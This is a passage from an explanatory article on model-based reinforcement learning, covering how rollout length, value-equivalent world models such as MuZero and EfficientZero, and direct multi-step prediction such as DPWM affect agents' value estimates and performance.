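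The resulting rollouts are far longer than MBPO's. Ni and colleagues examined 23 datasets with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In 21 of them, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers tested whether rollout length mattered by making the algorithm stop rollouts at lower levels of disagreement. The table shows the average normalized scores on four groups of tasks. The locomotion tasks involve running and hopping robots, Adroit involves handling objects, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The averages for the last two groups leave out tasks with a score of zero.

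| Stop above this percentile of recorded disagreement | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (longest rollouts) | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| 99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 90 (shortest rollouts) | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

In the worst failures, the value function predicted much higher returns than the policy earned. This supports the explanation that short rollouts inflated the value estimates. However, Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings only for the longest rollouts, so the table may exaggerate the difference.

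The comparison also used an algorithm without pessimism, NEUBAY. On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, slightly less than the best conservative method's 83.6. Long rollouts can therefore provide much of the benefit of a conservative penalty, but they do not clearly outperform one. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets and did best when the data were low in quality or reasonably varied.

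These results contradict the Hopper experiment less directly than they may seem to, because the two setups differed. Janner and colleagues made every rollout 200 steps long, even where the model was poor, and their agent could correct its value function with new experience. NEUBAY's model was also more stable. In one test without layer normalisation, its predicted states began to grow out of control after about ten steps. With 5 networks instead of 100, NEUBAY's average score on D4RL locomotion fell to 65.9.

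The approach did poorly on AntMaze, where NEUBAY averaged 28.8 across all six datasets, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. Ni and colleagues point to narrow data, frequent contact with the ground and walls, and rewards that arrive only at the goal. Adding an uncertainty penalty made the results worse.

NEUBAY's models all predicted state vectors, not images, so its long rollouts are not evidence that an image-based model could be rolled out for as many steps.

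### Longer rollouts from camera images

The robot study *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on that question. The team started with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They left it unchanged and trained a small additional policy to correct its actions.

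The large network needs images, so it would be awkward to use inside a latent world model. Tang and colleagues ran it only once per rollout, at the start, when a real image was available. It proposes 50 actions, which the method splits into groups of five. The small policy corrects the first group, the world model predicts the latent state that follows, and the policy uses that state to correct the next group. A rollout of 50 environment steps therefore needs ten world-model predictions.

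On a set of long simulated tasks, the original network succeeded 52.0% of the time and the corrected version 71.2%. Tang and colleagues also compared rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps on these tasks, and the longer ones produced better policies. They could not go beyond 50 steps without generating more actions with the large network.

Short rollouts were at a disadvantage for a reason specific to this method. It does not bootstrap at the end of a rollout, because its value function takes the next proposed action as input and none remains. The final step therefore contributes only its immediate reward, which is 1 if a detector finds that the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A 10-step rollout that starts early in the task will usually earn no reward.

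Value estimates can still spread between rollouts, since the last state of one may resemble a middle state of another. To encourage this, the method first starts rollouts near the end of the task, then gradually moves the starting points earlier. The experiment shows that longer rollouts helped an agent with no value estimate at the end of each rollout, but not that they would have helped an agent with a good one.

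How the world model was trained also mattered. A version trained only on one-step predictions produced a policy that succeeded 61.4% of the time. Tang and colleagues instead trained theirs on sequences in which its predictions gradually replaced the real latent states in its input. They also trained it to predict every step within each stretch of the sequence, which gave better results than training it to predict only the last step. Over 100 environment steps, its decoded images stayed much closer to the real ones than the one-step version's did.

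Their model also benefited from a decoder, whereas LeWorldModel planned better without one. Tang and colleagues suggest that learning a policy and a value function may take more visual detail than planning towards a goal image does.

### One predicted step can be too many

Short rollouts do not guarantee good results either. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO with one-step rollouts on OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections of simulated robot tasks that use the same physics engine and contain similar robots. MBPO learned faster than SAC on all six Gym tasks, but on 6 of 15 control-suite tasks it never improved on a random policy, although SAC made progress.

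Compounding error cannot explain this, because each rollout contained only one prediction. The one-step errors were often large. On two hopping tasks, the model's error was larger than the quantity it was supposed to predict. On one humanoid task, even a small proportion of predicted data severely harmed the policy.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so every predicted step was correct. The policy improved on tasks where it had previously failed completely. But on four of the six tasks in this test, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Something about learning so intensively from one-step rollouts caused problems even without model error.

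One possible cause is that MBPO made 20 updates per real step while SAC made one, and networks that train repeatedly on similar data can lose some of their ability to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and the value function helped MBPO on some tasks, especially those with a four-legged robot. Resets also helped SAC, which still did better than MBPO on most tasks when both used them.

A year later, the same researchers found two more specific faults, described in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards close to zero even for recorded steps with much higher rewards. The same network predicted both the reward and the change in state, which were on very different scales, so the loss gave the reward too little weight. Most of the value function's training data came from the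 model, and the value estimates fell far below the true returns.

Rescaling the model's outputs corrected the rewards, but MBPO still did worse than SAC. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then made the model predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one, which made its predictions less uncertain. With both changes, MBPO still did well on Gym, and it beat SAC on five of the seven tasks they now counted as failures, all but the two hopping tasks.

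These repairs may not suit every model. NEUBAY also predicts changes in the state, and its predictions remain useful for hundreds of steps. Puzzlingly, a repaired model often beat SAC even though a perfect one often did not. The two tests used different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Checking for uncertainty did not solve the problem. Two MBPO variants that filter, penalize or reject uncertain predictions failed in the same way until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the variants' models. This is probably because all the networks in an ensemble can share a flaw and make the same wrong prediction, such as a reward of zero, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

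### Which error matters more?

Whether to extend a rollout depends on how the value function's error compares with the model's. Suppose the value function is too high by δ everywhere, and one more prediction adds an error of m to the estimated value of the next state. Going from k to k + 1 steps reduces the value function's contribution to the total error from γᵏδ to γᵏ⁺¹δ. It also adds up to γᵏ⁺¹m of model error. The extra step is worthwhile if

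$$(1-\gamma)\,\delta > \gamma\,m$$

With γ = 0.99, a longer rollout helps only if the value function's error is more than 99 times the error added by the model. If the model's error shifts the estimated value by 0.05, the value function has to be wrong by about 5. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the ratio is 332, although value errors also tend to be larger when more of the future counts. This rule is cautious, because model errors can partly cancel out.

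The rollout length k affects the condition only through m, which tends to grow as a rollout moves away from the data. A fixed limit will therefore stop some rollouts too early and others too late, which is a good reason to decide at each step whether to continue, as MACURA and NEUBAY do.

For an agent that keeps collecting real experience, the model's error usually dominates after a few steps, because new experience keeps correcting the value function and a ratio of 99 is hard to exceed. This fits the Hopper results, where most of the benefit came from the first predicted step.

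The value function's error can dominate when those corrections are missing. In offline learning without pessimism, δ can keep growing through bootstrapping, so it is worth rolling out even a moderately accurate model for hundreds of steps. Long rollouts also help early in a task with rare rewards, when the value function's estimates don't yet reflect the reward at the goal. A rollout that reaches the goal provides that information, which bootstrapping cannot.

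In AntMaze, the value function and the learned model probably both have large errors. The reward is too rare for the value function to learn much, and contact makes the robot's movements hard to predict. Changing the stopping threshold made less difference there than in the other groups of tasks, and no setting came close to the best competing method.

The calculation treats δ and m as separate, but the value function often learns from the model's predictions. In the humanoid task, the model underestimated rewards, which made the value estimates too low as well. A longer rollout would have replaced those estimates with more underestimated rewards, so the remedy had to be a better reward model.

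## Can a model predict only what matters for value?

An agent mainly uses a rollout to estimate how much reward a plan will bring. A world model for that purpose can predict only rewards, values and promising actions, without predicting images. MuZero, the best-known agent of this kind, plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and set a record on Atari games in 2019. But such a model is reliable mainly for the rewards and policies it learned from, and many later agents also predict something about the next observation.

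### How MuZero works

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed MuZero from AlphaZero, an earlier program for the same three board games. AlphaZero used the rules of each game to look ahead. MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model made of three networks:

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation (h) | past observations | current latent state |
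| Dynamics (g) | latent state and action | reward and next latent state |
| Prediction (f) | latent state | policy and value |

For Atari games, h receives the last 32 frames and actions, and the latent state is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. MuZero has no decoder, and its loss, unlike a JEPA's loss, never compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of a real frame. The latent state can therefore represent the game in any way that lets the model predict rewards, values and policies correctly.

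### One training example

MuZero learns from short stretches of recorded play. Suppose that in one of them, the Pong ball is heading for a corner, the agent's paddle is too far away, and the agent loses the point three steps later. The representation network encodes the frames up to the start of the stretch. The dynamics network then runs for five steps, each time taking its own last latent state and the next recorded action. Training compares the predictions with these targets:

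| Step | Reward target | Value target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.997 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each value target is the discounted sum of the next ten recorded rewards, plus the discounted value, estimated by search, of the state that follows. The targets in the table are calculated assuming that this last value is 0 and that neither player scores again within those ten steps. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, the lost point contributes −0.997² = −0.994 to the target at step 0.

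The prediction network is also trained on a policy target, which comes from the search that the agent ran when it first played each step. If the search at step 0 tried moving down 30 times, staying 12 times and moving up 8 times, the targets for those actions are 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. The network learns to propose the actions that a search would favour.

Write u for the recorded reward, z for the value target and π for the search's policy. Leaving out a small penalty on large network weights, the loss is

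$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},\,r^k)+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},\,v^k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\,p^k)\Big]$$

where $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the predictions at step k, and the reward term starts at k = 1.

If the model predicts a reward of 0 at step 3, training passes the error back through three applications of g and one of h. It adjusts both networks so that the latent state at step 0 contains more information about the ball's course and the paddle's position. A video playing behind the court would not change any of the targets, so the loss would not train the networks to encode it.

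For these five steps, g learns from its own outputs, so training covers some of the distribution shift that occurs in a rollout.

### Searching with the model

Before each move, MuZero looks ahead using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures one latent state at a time. Each simulation starts from the current state and repeatedly follows the action with the highest score:

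$$Q(s,a) + 1.25\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average return that the search has found after this action so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability that the policy gives the action. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. (The full formula has another term, which is negligible in short searches.)

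When a simulation reaches an untried action, g predicts the reward and the next latent state, and f predicts that state's policy and value. The search then updates Q along the path, bootstrapping from the new value. After 50 simulations in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game, the agent picks an action according to how often the search tried each one.

The policy strongly influences which actions the search tries. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a probability of 10% gets a bonus of 0.88. One with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.009, so the search will probably never try it.

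In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, although it had to learn the rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time. MuZero used 20 billion frames of play to reach that score.

Looking ahead helped much more in Go than on Atari. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but its play kept improving as search time increased to 10 seconds, and it matched a search that used the true rules. On Atari, the policy network already played well without any search, and the benefit of searching was small and levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the Atari model was less accurate than the Go model.

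MuZero had two close forerunners in 2017. The *predictron*, by Silver and colleagues, rolls out an abstract model and learns to make the sum of its predicted rewards match the real value, but it has no actions, so it cannot compare plans. *Value prediction networks*, by Oh, Singh and Lee, add actions and a simple search but, unlike MuZero, don't predict a policy to guide the search.

### When are two models equivalent?

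Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise account of what such models have to get right. It uses the *Bellman update*, the calculation by which an agent revises the value of a state. For a policy π, a value function v, and a model that gives rewards r and next states s′, the updated value is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

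where the average is over the policy's actions and the model's next states. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same calculation with a different model. The two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in V$$

An agent that uses only those policies and functions would compute the same values with either model, so it can use the simpler one.

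The larger the sets of policies and functions, the fewer models qualify. If the sets include every possible policy and function, only the true model qualifies. Grimm and colleagues also calculated how fast the choice narrows. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 39,600 free parameters. Requiring it to be right for 4 sufficiently different policies and 50 sufficiently different value functions leaves at most 20,000, and requiring it to be right for 100 such functions leaves none.

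A model that is right for two value functions is also right for any weighted sum of them, so it is enough to check a set of basic functions that the agent can combine to build all the others.

On three small tasks, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state. Both kinds had limited capacity and learned from random play. The value-equivalent models led to better policies throughout, especially when capacity was tightest. One would expect them to help most there, because a small model can't represent everything.

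### A state worth 5 that never occurs

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The next state is worth 5 on average. A model that always predicts one state worth 5 gives the same Bellman update, so it is value equivalent for this value function, even if that state never occurs in the real environment.

Although averaging two possible images gives a useless blur, an average of possible values is still useful because the agent chooses between actions by comparing their expected values.

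Now suppose the task changes, and the same two states are worth 8 and 0. The correct value is then 4, and a model that predicted both states with their correct probabilities would give it immediately. The value-equivalent model still predicts its single invented state, and nothing guarantees that the new value function will assign 4 to it.

A model that has learned only what matters for one reward function may lack the information needed for another. This weakens a main advantage of planning with a world model, which is that one model can serve many goals, as it did for Thrun and colleagues' robot arm.

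### Measuring a model's error in value

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a way to train models for this purpose. They consider it overkill to fit the full distribution of next states if the agent will only use it to compute values. For a value function V, their loss measures how far the model's expected next value is from the true one:

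$$\Big|\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,[V(s')] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat{p}}\,[V(s')]\;\Big|$$

Here p is the true distribution of next states and p̂ is the model's. The agent doesn't know the right V in advance, so the method minimizes the largest error over all the value functions the agent could represent.

How much a model can leave out without increasing its loss depends on which value functions are possible. If all of them were constant, every model would have a loss of zero, however wrong its predictions. Asadi and colleagues later proved that if they include every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the largest error equals the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. In that case, the model can leave out very little about the next state.

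Finding the worst-case value function can be hard. Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018) uses the agent's current value function instead. The method fits the model to that function, uses the model to compute a better value function, and repeats.

Measuring error in value also gives a simpler bound on how errors compound. Suppose the rewards are known and the policy is fixed. Let V be the policy's true value function, V̂ the one computed with the model, and $\epsilon_V$ the largest value of the loss above in any state. One step of the model adds an error of at most $\gamma\epsilon_V$. Any error in the next state's value also carries over, but only as a discounted average, which can't enlarge it. The largest difference between V and V̂ therefore satisfies

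$$\|V - \hat{V}\| \le \gamma\,\epsilon_V + \gamma\,\|V - \hat{V}\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|V - \hat{V}\| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_V}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_V$ = 0.01, the value is off by at most 0.99 points. The bound has no Lipschitz constant, so it holds even in a chaotic environment. The difficulty is keeping $\epsilon_V$ small. If a Pong model misplaces the ball by one pixel at the edge of the paddle, the value error can be almost a whole point. The error must also be small in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

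Value-aware losses at first gave disappointing results with deep networks. As a compromise, *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the ordinary squared prediction error but weights it by the gradient of the value function. An error in the ball's position then counts more where a small change in position would change the value a lot.

### Random predictions and value losses

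In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues studied a family of losses that includes MuZero's and Farahmand's, and found a flaw that appears when the model's predictions are random.

In practice, training compares one recorded outcome with one outcome drawn from the model and squares the difference in value. In the earlier example, where the action leads to a state worth 0 or 10, the two values differ half the time even if the model is exactly right. The squared difference is then 100, so the average loss is 50. The correction in the last column is explained below.

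| Model's prediction | Average loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A state worth 0 or 10, with equal chance | 50 | 25 |
| Always a state worth 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Always the state worth 10 | 50 | 50 |

The loss is lower for a model that predicts the invented state than for the exact model. It is also the same for the exact model and one that always predicts the better outcome. This happens because the loss includes the variance of the model's own predictions, so training favours models that are less random than the environment. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by estimating the variance from several predictions and subtracting it. The exact model and the value-equivalent one then have the same loss, and the one that always predicts the better outcome has a higher loss.

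MuZero's loss causes another problem because it also trains the value function on predicted states. Suppose the model is exact and draws the state worth 0. Half the time, the recorded game went to the state worth 10, so training pushes the drawn state's value towards 10. Over many examples, both states end up with a value of 5. Subtracting the variance doesn't guarantee the right value for each state, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function with a separate, standard loss.

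MuZero avoids both problems because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the expected next value perfectly even in a random environment. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and training may not find it.

The proof also covers only one step, and averaging can fail over longer rollouts if the agent can react to what happens. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails, and the agent wins 10 points by naming the side it sees. A competent agent always wins, so the situation before the toss is worth 10. A deterministic model has a single latent state for what follows the toss. If the model learned from random guesses, either guess earns 5 points on average in that state, so searching past the toss gives a value of 5.

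In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss generally gave the most accurate values, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues then trained larger agents on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. The correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. A deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks, but stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. This may be because randomness makes a model's mistakes harder to exploit.

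### Policies that MuZero has not tried

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up to Grimm and colleagues' paper, shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimizing a variant of MuZero's loss also minimizes a value-equivalence loss for the policy that collected the data. The result doesn't extend to other policies, including the better policies that an agent looks for when it plans.

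He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on 80 trained agents in three deterministic environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They rolled out each agent's model with a given sequence of actions, added up the predicted rewards, and compared the total with the total reward the same actions would produce in the real environment.

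Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were very accurate only over short horizons. The error grew steadily up to the number of steps used in training, which was five in Breakout and ten in the other two. It was also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

He and colleagues then used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which were usually better. An agent can't find a better policy by searching its model if the model's estimate of that policy's value is badly wrong. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the rewards to differ much.

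To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues isolated the model's contribution. They removed the policy's influence on the search, so that it explored all actions equally, and replaced the value function with random rollouts in the model. The search worked with the true dynamics, but with the learned model it worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely in the other two environments.

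Bringing back the policy improved the search, which then found somewhat better actions than the policy alone did for the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy saves time and also keeps the search near actions for which the model is accurate. In the pole task, they confirmed that the model's errors were smaller along the paths that a guided search explored.

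The free search was a harsh test because it ran the models for up to 128 steps on the spacecraft task and 32 in Breakout, far beyond the lengths they were trained on. MuZero normally bootstraps from its value function after a short path, and with the value function in place, searching substantially improved on the policy in all three environments. These models therefore can't support long, unguided planning, but they can still help when used the way MuZero uses them.

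Go appears to be an exception, since MuZero's Go model supported searches a hundred times longer than those in training. But a policy and a value function guided those searches, so they don't show that the model would be accurate for arbitrary moves.

### Adding observations back in

A model trained only on rewards and values may need a great deal of experience. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that a reward is a single number and is often zero, while value targets are noisy because they depend on the agent's own estimates. These signals provide little information for learning how a latent state of at least several hundred numbers should change.

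EfficientZero adds a *consistency loss* to MuZero. After each predicted step, it encodes the real next frame and trains the predicted latent state to match that encoding, with a stop-gradient on the target. This is a form of joint-embedding prediction. The agent still has no decoder, but every recorded frame now provides hundreds of training targets, even when the reward is zero.

EfficientZero makes two other changes. The first is to predict the total reward over several steps instead of each reward separately, because the timing of individual rewards is hard to predict in long rollouts. When the ball in Pong is about to pass the paddle, for example, it is easy to predict that the agent will lose a point soon, but hard to predict at which step. On recorded Pong games, predicting the total gave a much lower error on unseen data after five predicted steps. The second change is to recalculate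 value targets from old recordings, in which the agent was following an outdated policy.

Ye and colleagues tested the agent on the Atari 100k benchmark. In this table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is a human's:

| Agent | Mean of 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Without the total-reward prediction | 1.48 | 0.55 |
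| Without the recalculated values | 1.47 | 0.84 |

The mean depends heavily on a few games. Breakout alone, at about 14 times the human score, contributes 0.55 to EfficientZero's mean. But removing the consistency loss also caused the largest drop in the median, so the loss helped in more than one or two games.

Ye and colleagues also trained decoders to reconstruct images from the latent states of trained agents. Without the consistency loss, the decoder could recover the current frame but not later frames from the predicted states. The encoder had kept the visual information, but the dynamics model did not preserve it in a usable form in its predictions. With the consistency loss, the decoder could also recover the basic content of the later frames.

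Hafner and colleagues blocked either reconstruction or the prediction of rewards and values from shaping DreamerV3's latent state. They still trained the parts of the agent that predict rewards and values. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This result is specific to DreamerV3's design and the amounts of experience it used, so it doesn't show that value prediction must fail with more data.

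Atari scores suggest that the amount of data matters. With 200 million frames per game, MuZero scored 0 in Freeway and 100 in Private Eye, two games where rewards are rare, while DreamerV3 scored 34 and 26,432. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 20 billion frames, and it reached 33 and about 15,300. However, PPO, a model-free method that also learns without reconstructing images, scored 33 in Freeway with 200 million frames, so the lack of observation prediction can't fully explain MuZero's score of 0. MuZero also did better than DreamerV3 in some games, including Breakout, where it scored 799 to DreamerV3's 384.

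### The mixture that agents use now

Most leading agents now combine both kinds of prediction. In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint forces, these agents usually predict rewards, values and the encoding of the next observation. TD-MPC2 does this, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents that agent as the point where the different approaches converge. The Dreamer agents also predict rewards, but most, unlike R2-Dreamer, reconstruct the observation instead of predicting its encoding.

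Experiments by Voelcker and colleagues (2025) support the mixture used in continuous control. Farahmand's value-aware loss, which had a reputation for instability, trained reliably with a modern latent-state design. On the humanoid tasks, though, the agents made no real progress until the researchers added a loss for predicting the next latent state.

The consistency loss and the value loss can conflict in a random environment. In the example with states worth 0 and 10, a deterministic model with a consistency loss learns to predict the average of the two states' encodings. If the value function is linear in the latent state, this average has a value of 5, which is correct. The average can also help if the task changes and the states are now worth 8 and 0, since another linear value function would give 4. But value functions are usually nonlinear neural networks. The value at the average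 could then be almost anything, and the value loss will pull the prediction away from it.

### Video without rewards

Models that predict observations can also learn from recordings without rewards. Internet video shows how objects move and what people do with them, but it contains no reward signal. With such video, MuZero's loss would have no reward targets and no rewards to add up into value targets. It would also have no policy targets, because these come from a search that relies on predicted rewards and values.

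Training with an observation loss requires only the frames and, for a model that plans, the actions. The actions can be added later in training. V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from internet video before it learned from robot recordings. Hafner and colleagues suggest that, because DreamerV3 relies on reconstruction, similar agents could be pretrained on unlabelled video.

People can also add rewards to existing recordings, by hand or with a classifier such as the one Tang and colleagues used to detect completed tasks. A value-based model could then learn from those recordings, but each new task would need new labels. A model that predicts observations can learn from the same recordings once, and people can specify the reward function after they choose a task.

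## Can a model jump ahead instead of predicting every step?

To predict where the Pong ball will be in 60 steps, a rollout first has to predict the 59 positions in between, and each prediction can add an error. Researchers can instead train a model to take the current observation and the next 60 actions and output the observation 60 steps later in a single pass. This *direct prediction* never feeds a prediction back into the model, but the mapping is harder to learn, and the agent may miss what happens in between.

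### What a jump saves and what it costs

For a jump of K steps, a direct model *g* computes

$$\hat{s}_{t+K} = g(s_t,\,a_t,\,a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+K-1})$$

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the error of this single prediction with the Lipschitz bound for a rollout. In the earlier example with L = 1.1, that bound was 11.6 court widths after 50 steps, so almost any direct model would have a better guarantee. With L = 0.9, the bound was 0.099 court widths, which is much harder to beat. The actual error of a rollout is often far below the bound, so only experiments can show which method is more accurate.

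A model that jumps ahead is harder to train. In a game with four actions, a one-step model has to learn what each action does in each state. A model that predicts 100 steps ahead directly has to learn the results of whole action sequences. There are 4¹⁰⁰ of these, or about 10⁶⁰, and the training data contain almost none of them. A one-step model can handle an unfamiliar sequence by applying the same rule at each step, but a direct model has to generalize from the sequences it was trained on.

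In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) built an early version with a separate function for each number of steps ahead, from 1 to H. Every function predicts from the same real state, so the model never takes its own output as a starting point. When a policy acts in the model, it still chooses each action from a predicted state, so a bad prediction can lead to a wrong action.

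Asadi and colleagues derived a bound on the error of an H-step return. In this bound, a one-step model's error at step h counts H − h times because it affects all the later states. A direct model predicts each future state in a single jump, so each of its errors counts once. For H = 8, this cuts the main term of the bound to a quarter, provided that the direct model's error grows slowly with distance. On three small control tasks, with at most eight steps of look-ahead, agents learned at least as well with the direct model as with a one-step model. Asadi and colleagues left image-based tasks to future work.

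*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares direct prediction with rolling out a one-step model in stable linear systems. When the model receives the full state and there is plenty of data, rolling out a one-step model gives the lowest error. The direct method has to fit a separate predictor for each distance, which makes part of its squared error H times as large. Direct prediction can be considerably more accurate if the model receives only part of the state.

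For example, suppose a camera takes four evenly spaced photos of a swing per cycle, and a linear model predicts the next photo from the current one alone. A single photo doesn't show which way the swing is moving, so the model's best prediction is the midpoint, and a rollout then predicts the midpoint forever. But two photos later the swing is always at the opposite position, which a direct two-step model can easily learn. Single images usually omit part of the state, so this example favours direct prediction from images, although giving the one-step model a memory would also solve the problem.

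### The Direct Prediction World Model

Li and colleagues extended the jump to 100 steps and beyond with their Direct Prediction World Model (DPWM). An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state, and a transformer compresses the whole action sequence into 256 numbers. A third network combines these two outputs to predict the endpoint. For images, a decoder then produces the frame. Each training example has a random length of up to 100 steps, and the loss is the squared error at the endpoint alone.

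An ordinary one-step model could also learn from an endpoint loss, but the error would have to pass back through 100 applications of the model, which takes a lot of memory and is often unstable. In DPWM, the error passes through the same number of layers for any jump length.

The main tests used state vectors from four simulated robots. For Cheetah, a running robot, the recordings came from an expert policy interspersed with short bursts of random actions. The table compares DPWM's squared error with that of two other models. ADM, an "any-step" model, learned from sequences of up to three steps and chained its predictions to predict further ahead. MoSim, the physics-based model whose errors grew exponentially in *SmallWorlds*, predicted one step at a time.

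| Steps ahead | DPWM | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 17.4 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 25.6 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 34.1 | diverged |

DPWM had the lowest error at 100 steps on all four robots, with both expert and random actions. But MoSim was more accurate for Cheetah at 200 steps with random actions (an error of 0.32 against DPWM's 0.51), and on some tasks the other models were more accurate at a single step.

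The large gap between DPWM and ADM could come from the jump or from training on longer sequences. To separate the two, Li and colleagues retrained ADM on sequences of up to 100 steps and compared the models on a walking humanoid, this time with errors on a normalized scale:

| Steps ahead | DPWM | ADM, trained to 100 steps | ADM, trained to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
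| 100 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

At 100 steps, retraining closed 93% of the gap. ADM still processes actions one at a time, updating a hidden state after each, so sequential processing was not the main problem. Li and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the architecture. However, training on longer sequences made short predictions worse, and the version of ADM trained on three steps was by far the best at predicting one step.

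The expert recordings may make direct prediction look easier than it would be in planning. The expert chose each action after observing the robot, so the last few actions contain clues about the robot's state near the endpoint that a planner's candidate actions lack. When the researchers tested the humanoid model on random actions, its error at 100 steps rose from 0.27 to 0.61, though unfamiliar states could also explain the increase. With random actions in both training and testing, DPWM still beat MoSim on Cheetah at 100 steps, but only by 0.19 to 0.32.

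### Jumping ahead in Pong

DPWM's image test used Pong and started from a single frame of 160 by 160 pixels. Each model step covered four game frames. The mean squared pixel error was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ after one step, 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ after 16 and 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ after 100, and it stayed near that level up to 400 steps. In a 70-step example, the predicted frames looked close to the real ones.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The recorded player moved its paddle to follow the ball, so the actions reveal much of the ball's path, including information that the single starting frame lacks. The pixel error is also a poor measure of how well the model predicts the ball. Erasing a white ball of eight pixels from a black frame of this size would add an error of only 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the average error could be 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ even if the ball were missing or misplaced in many frames.

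The only baseline in Pong was the retrained ADM, whose error at 100 steps was 6.9 × 10⁻⁴. The test didn't include an ordinary one-step model, so it can't show how much direct prediction helps with images.

Li and colleagues did not use DPWM for planning or for training a policy. An endpoint prediction alone could mislead a planner, because a robot that reaches its goal may have knocked over a glass on the way. DPWM can also predict the observations after 1, 2, 3 and more steps, but it makes each prediction independently, so they may not form a consistent path. The experiments also covered only deterministic environments. In a random one, minimising the squared error would lead DPWM to predict an average of all the possible endpoints, and there are usually far more of these after 100 steps than after one.

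### Predicting a whole trajectory at once

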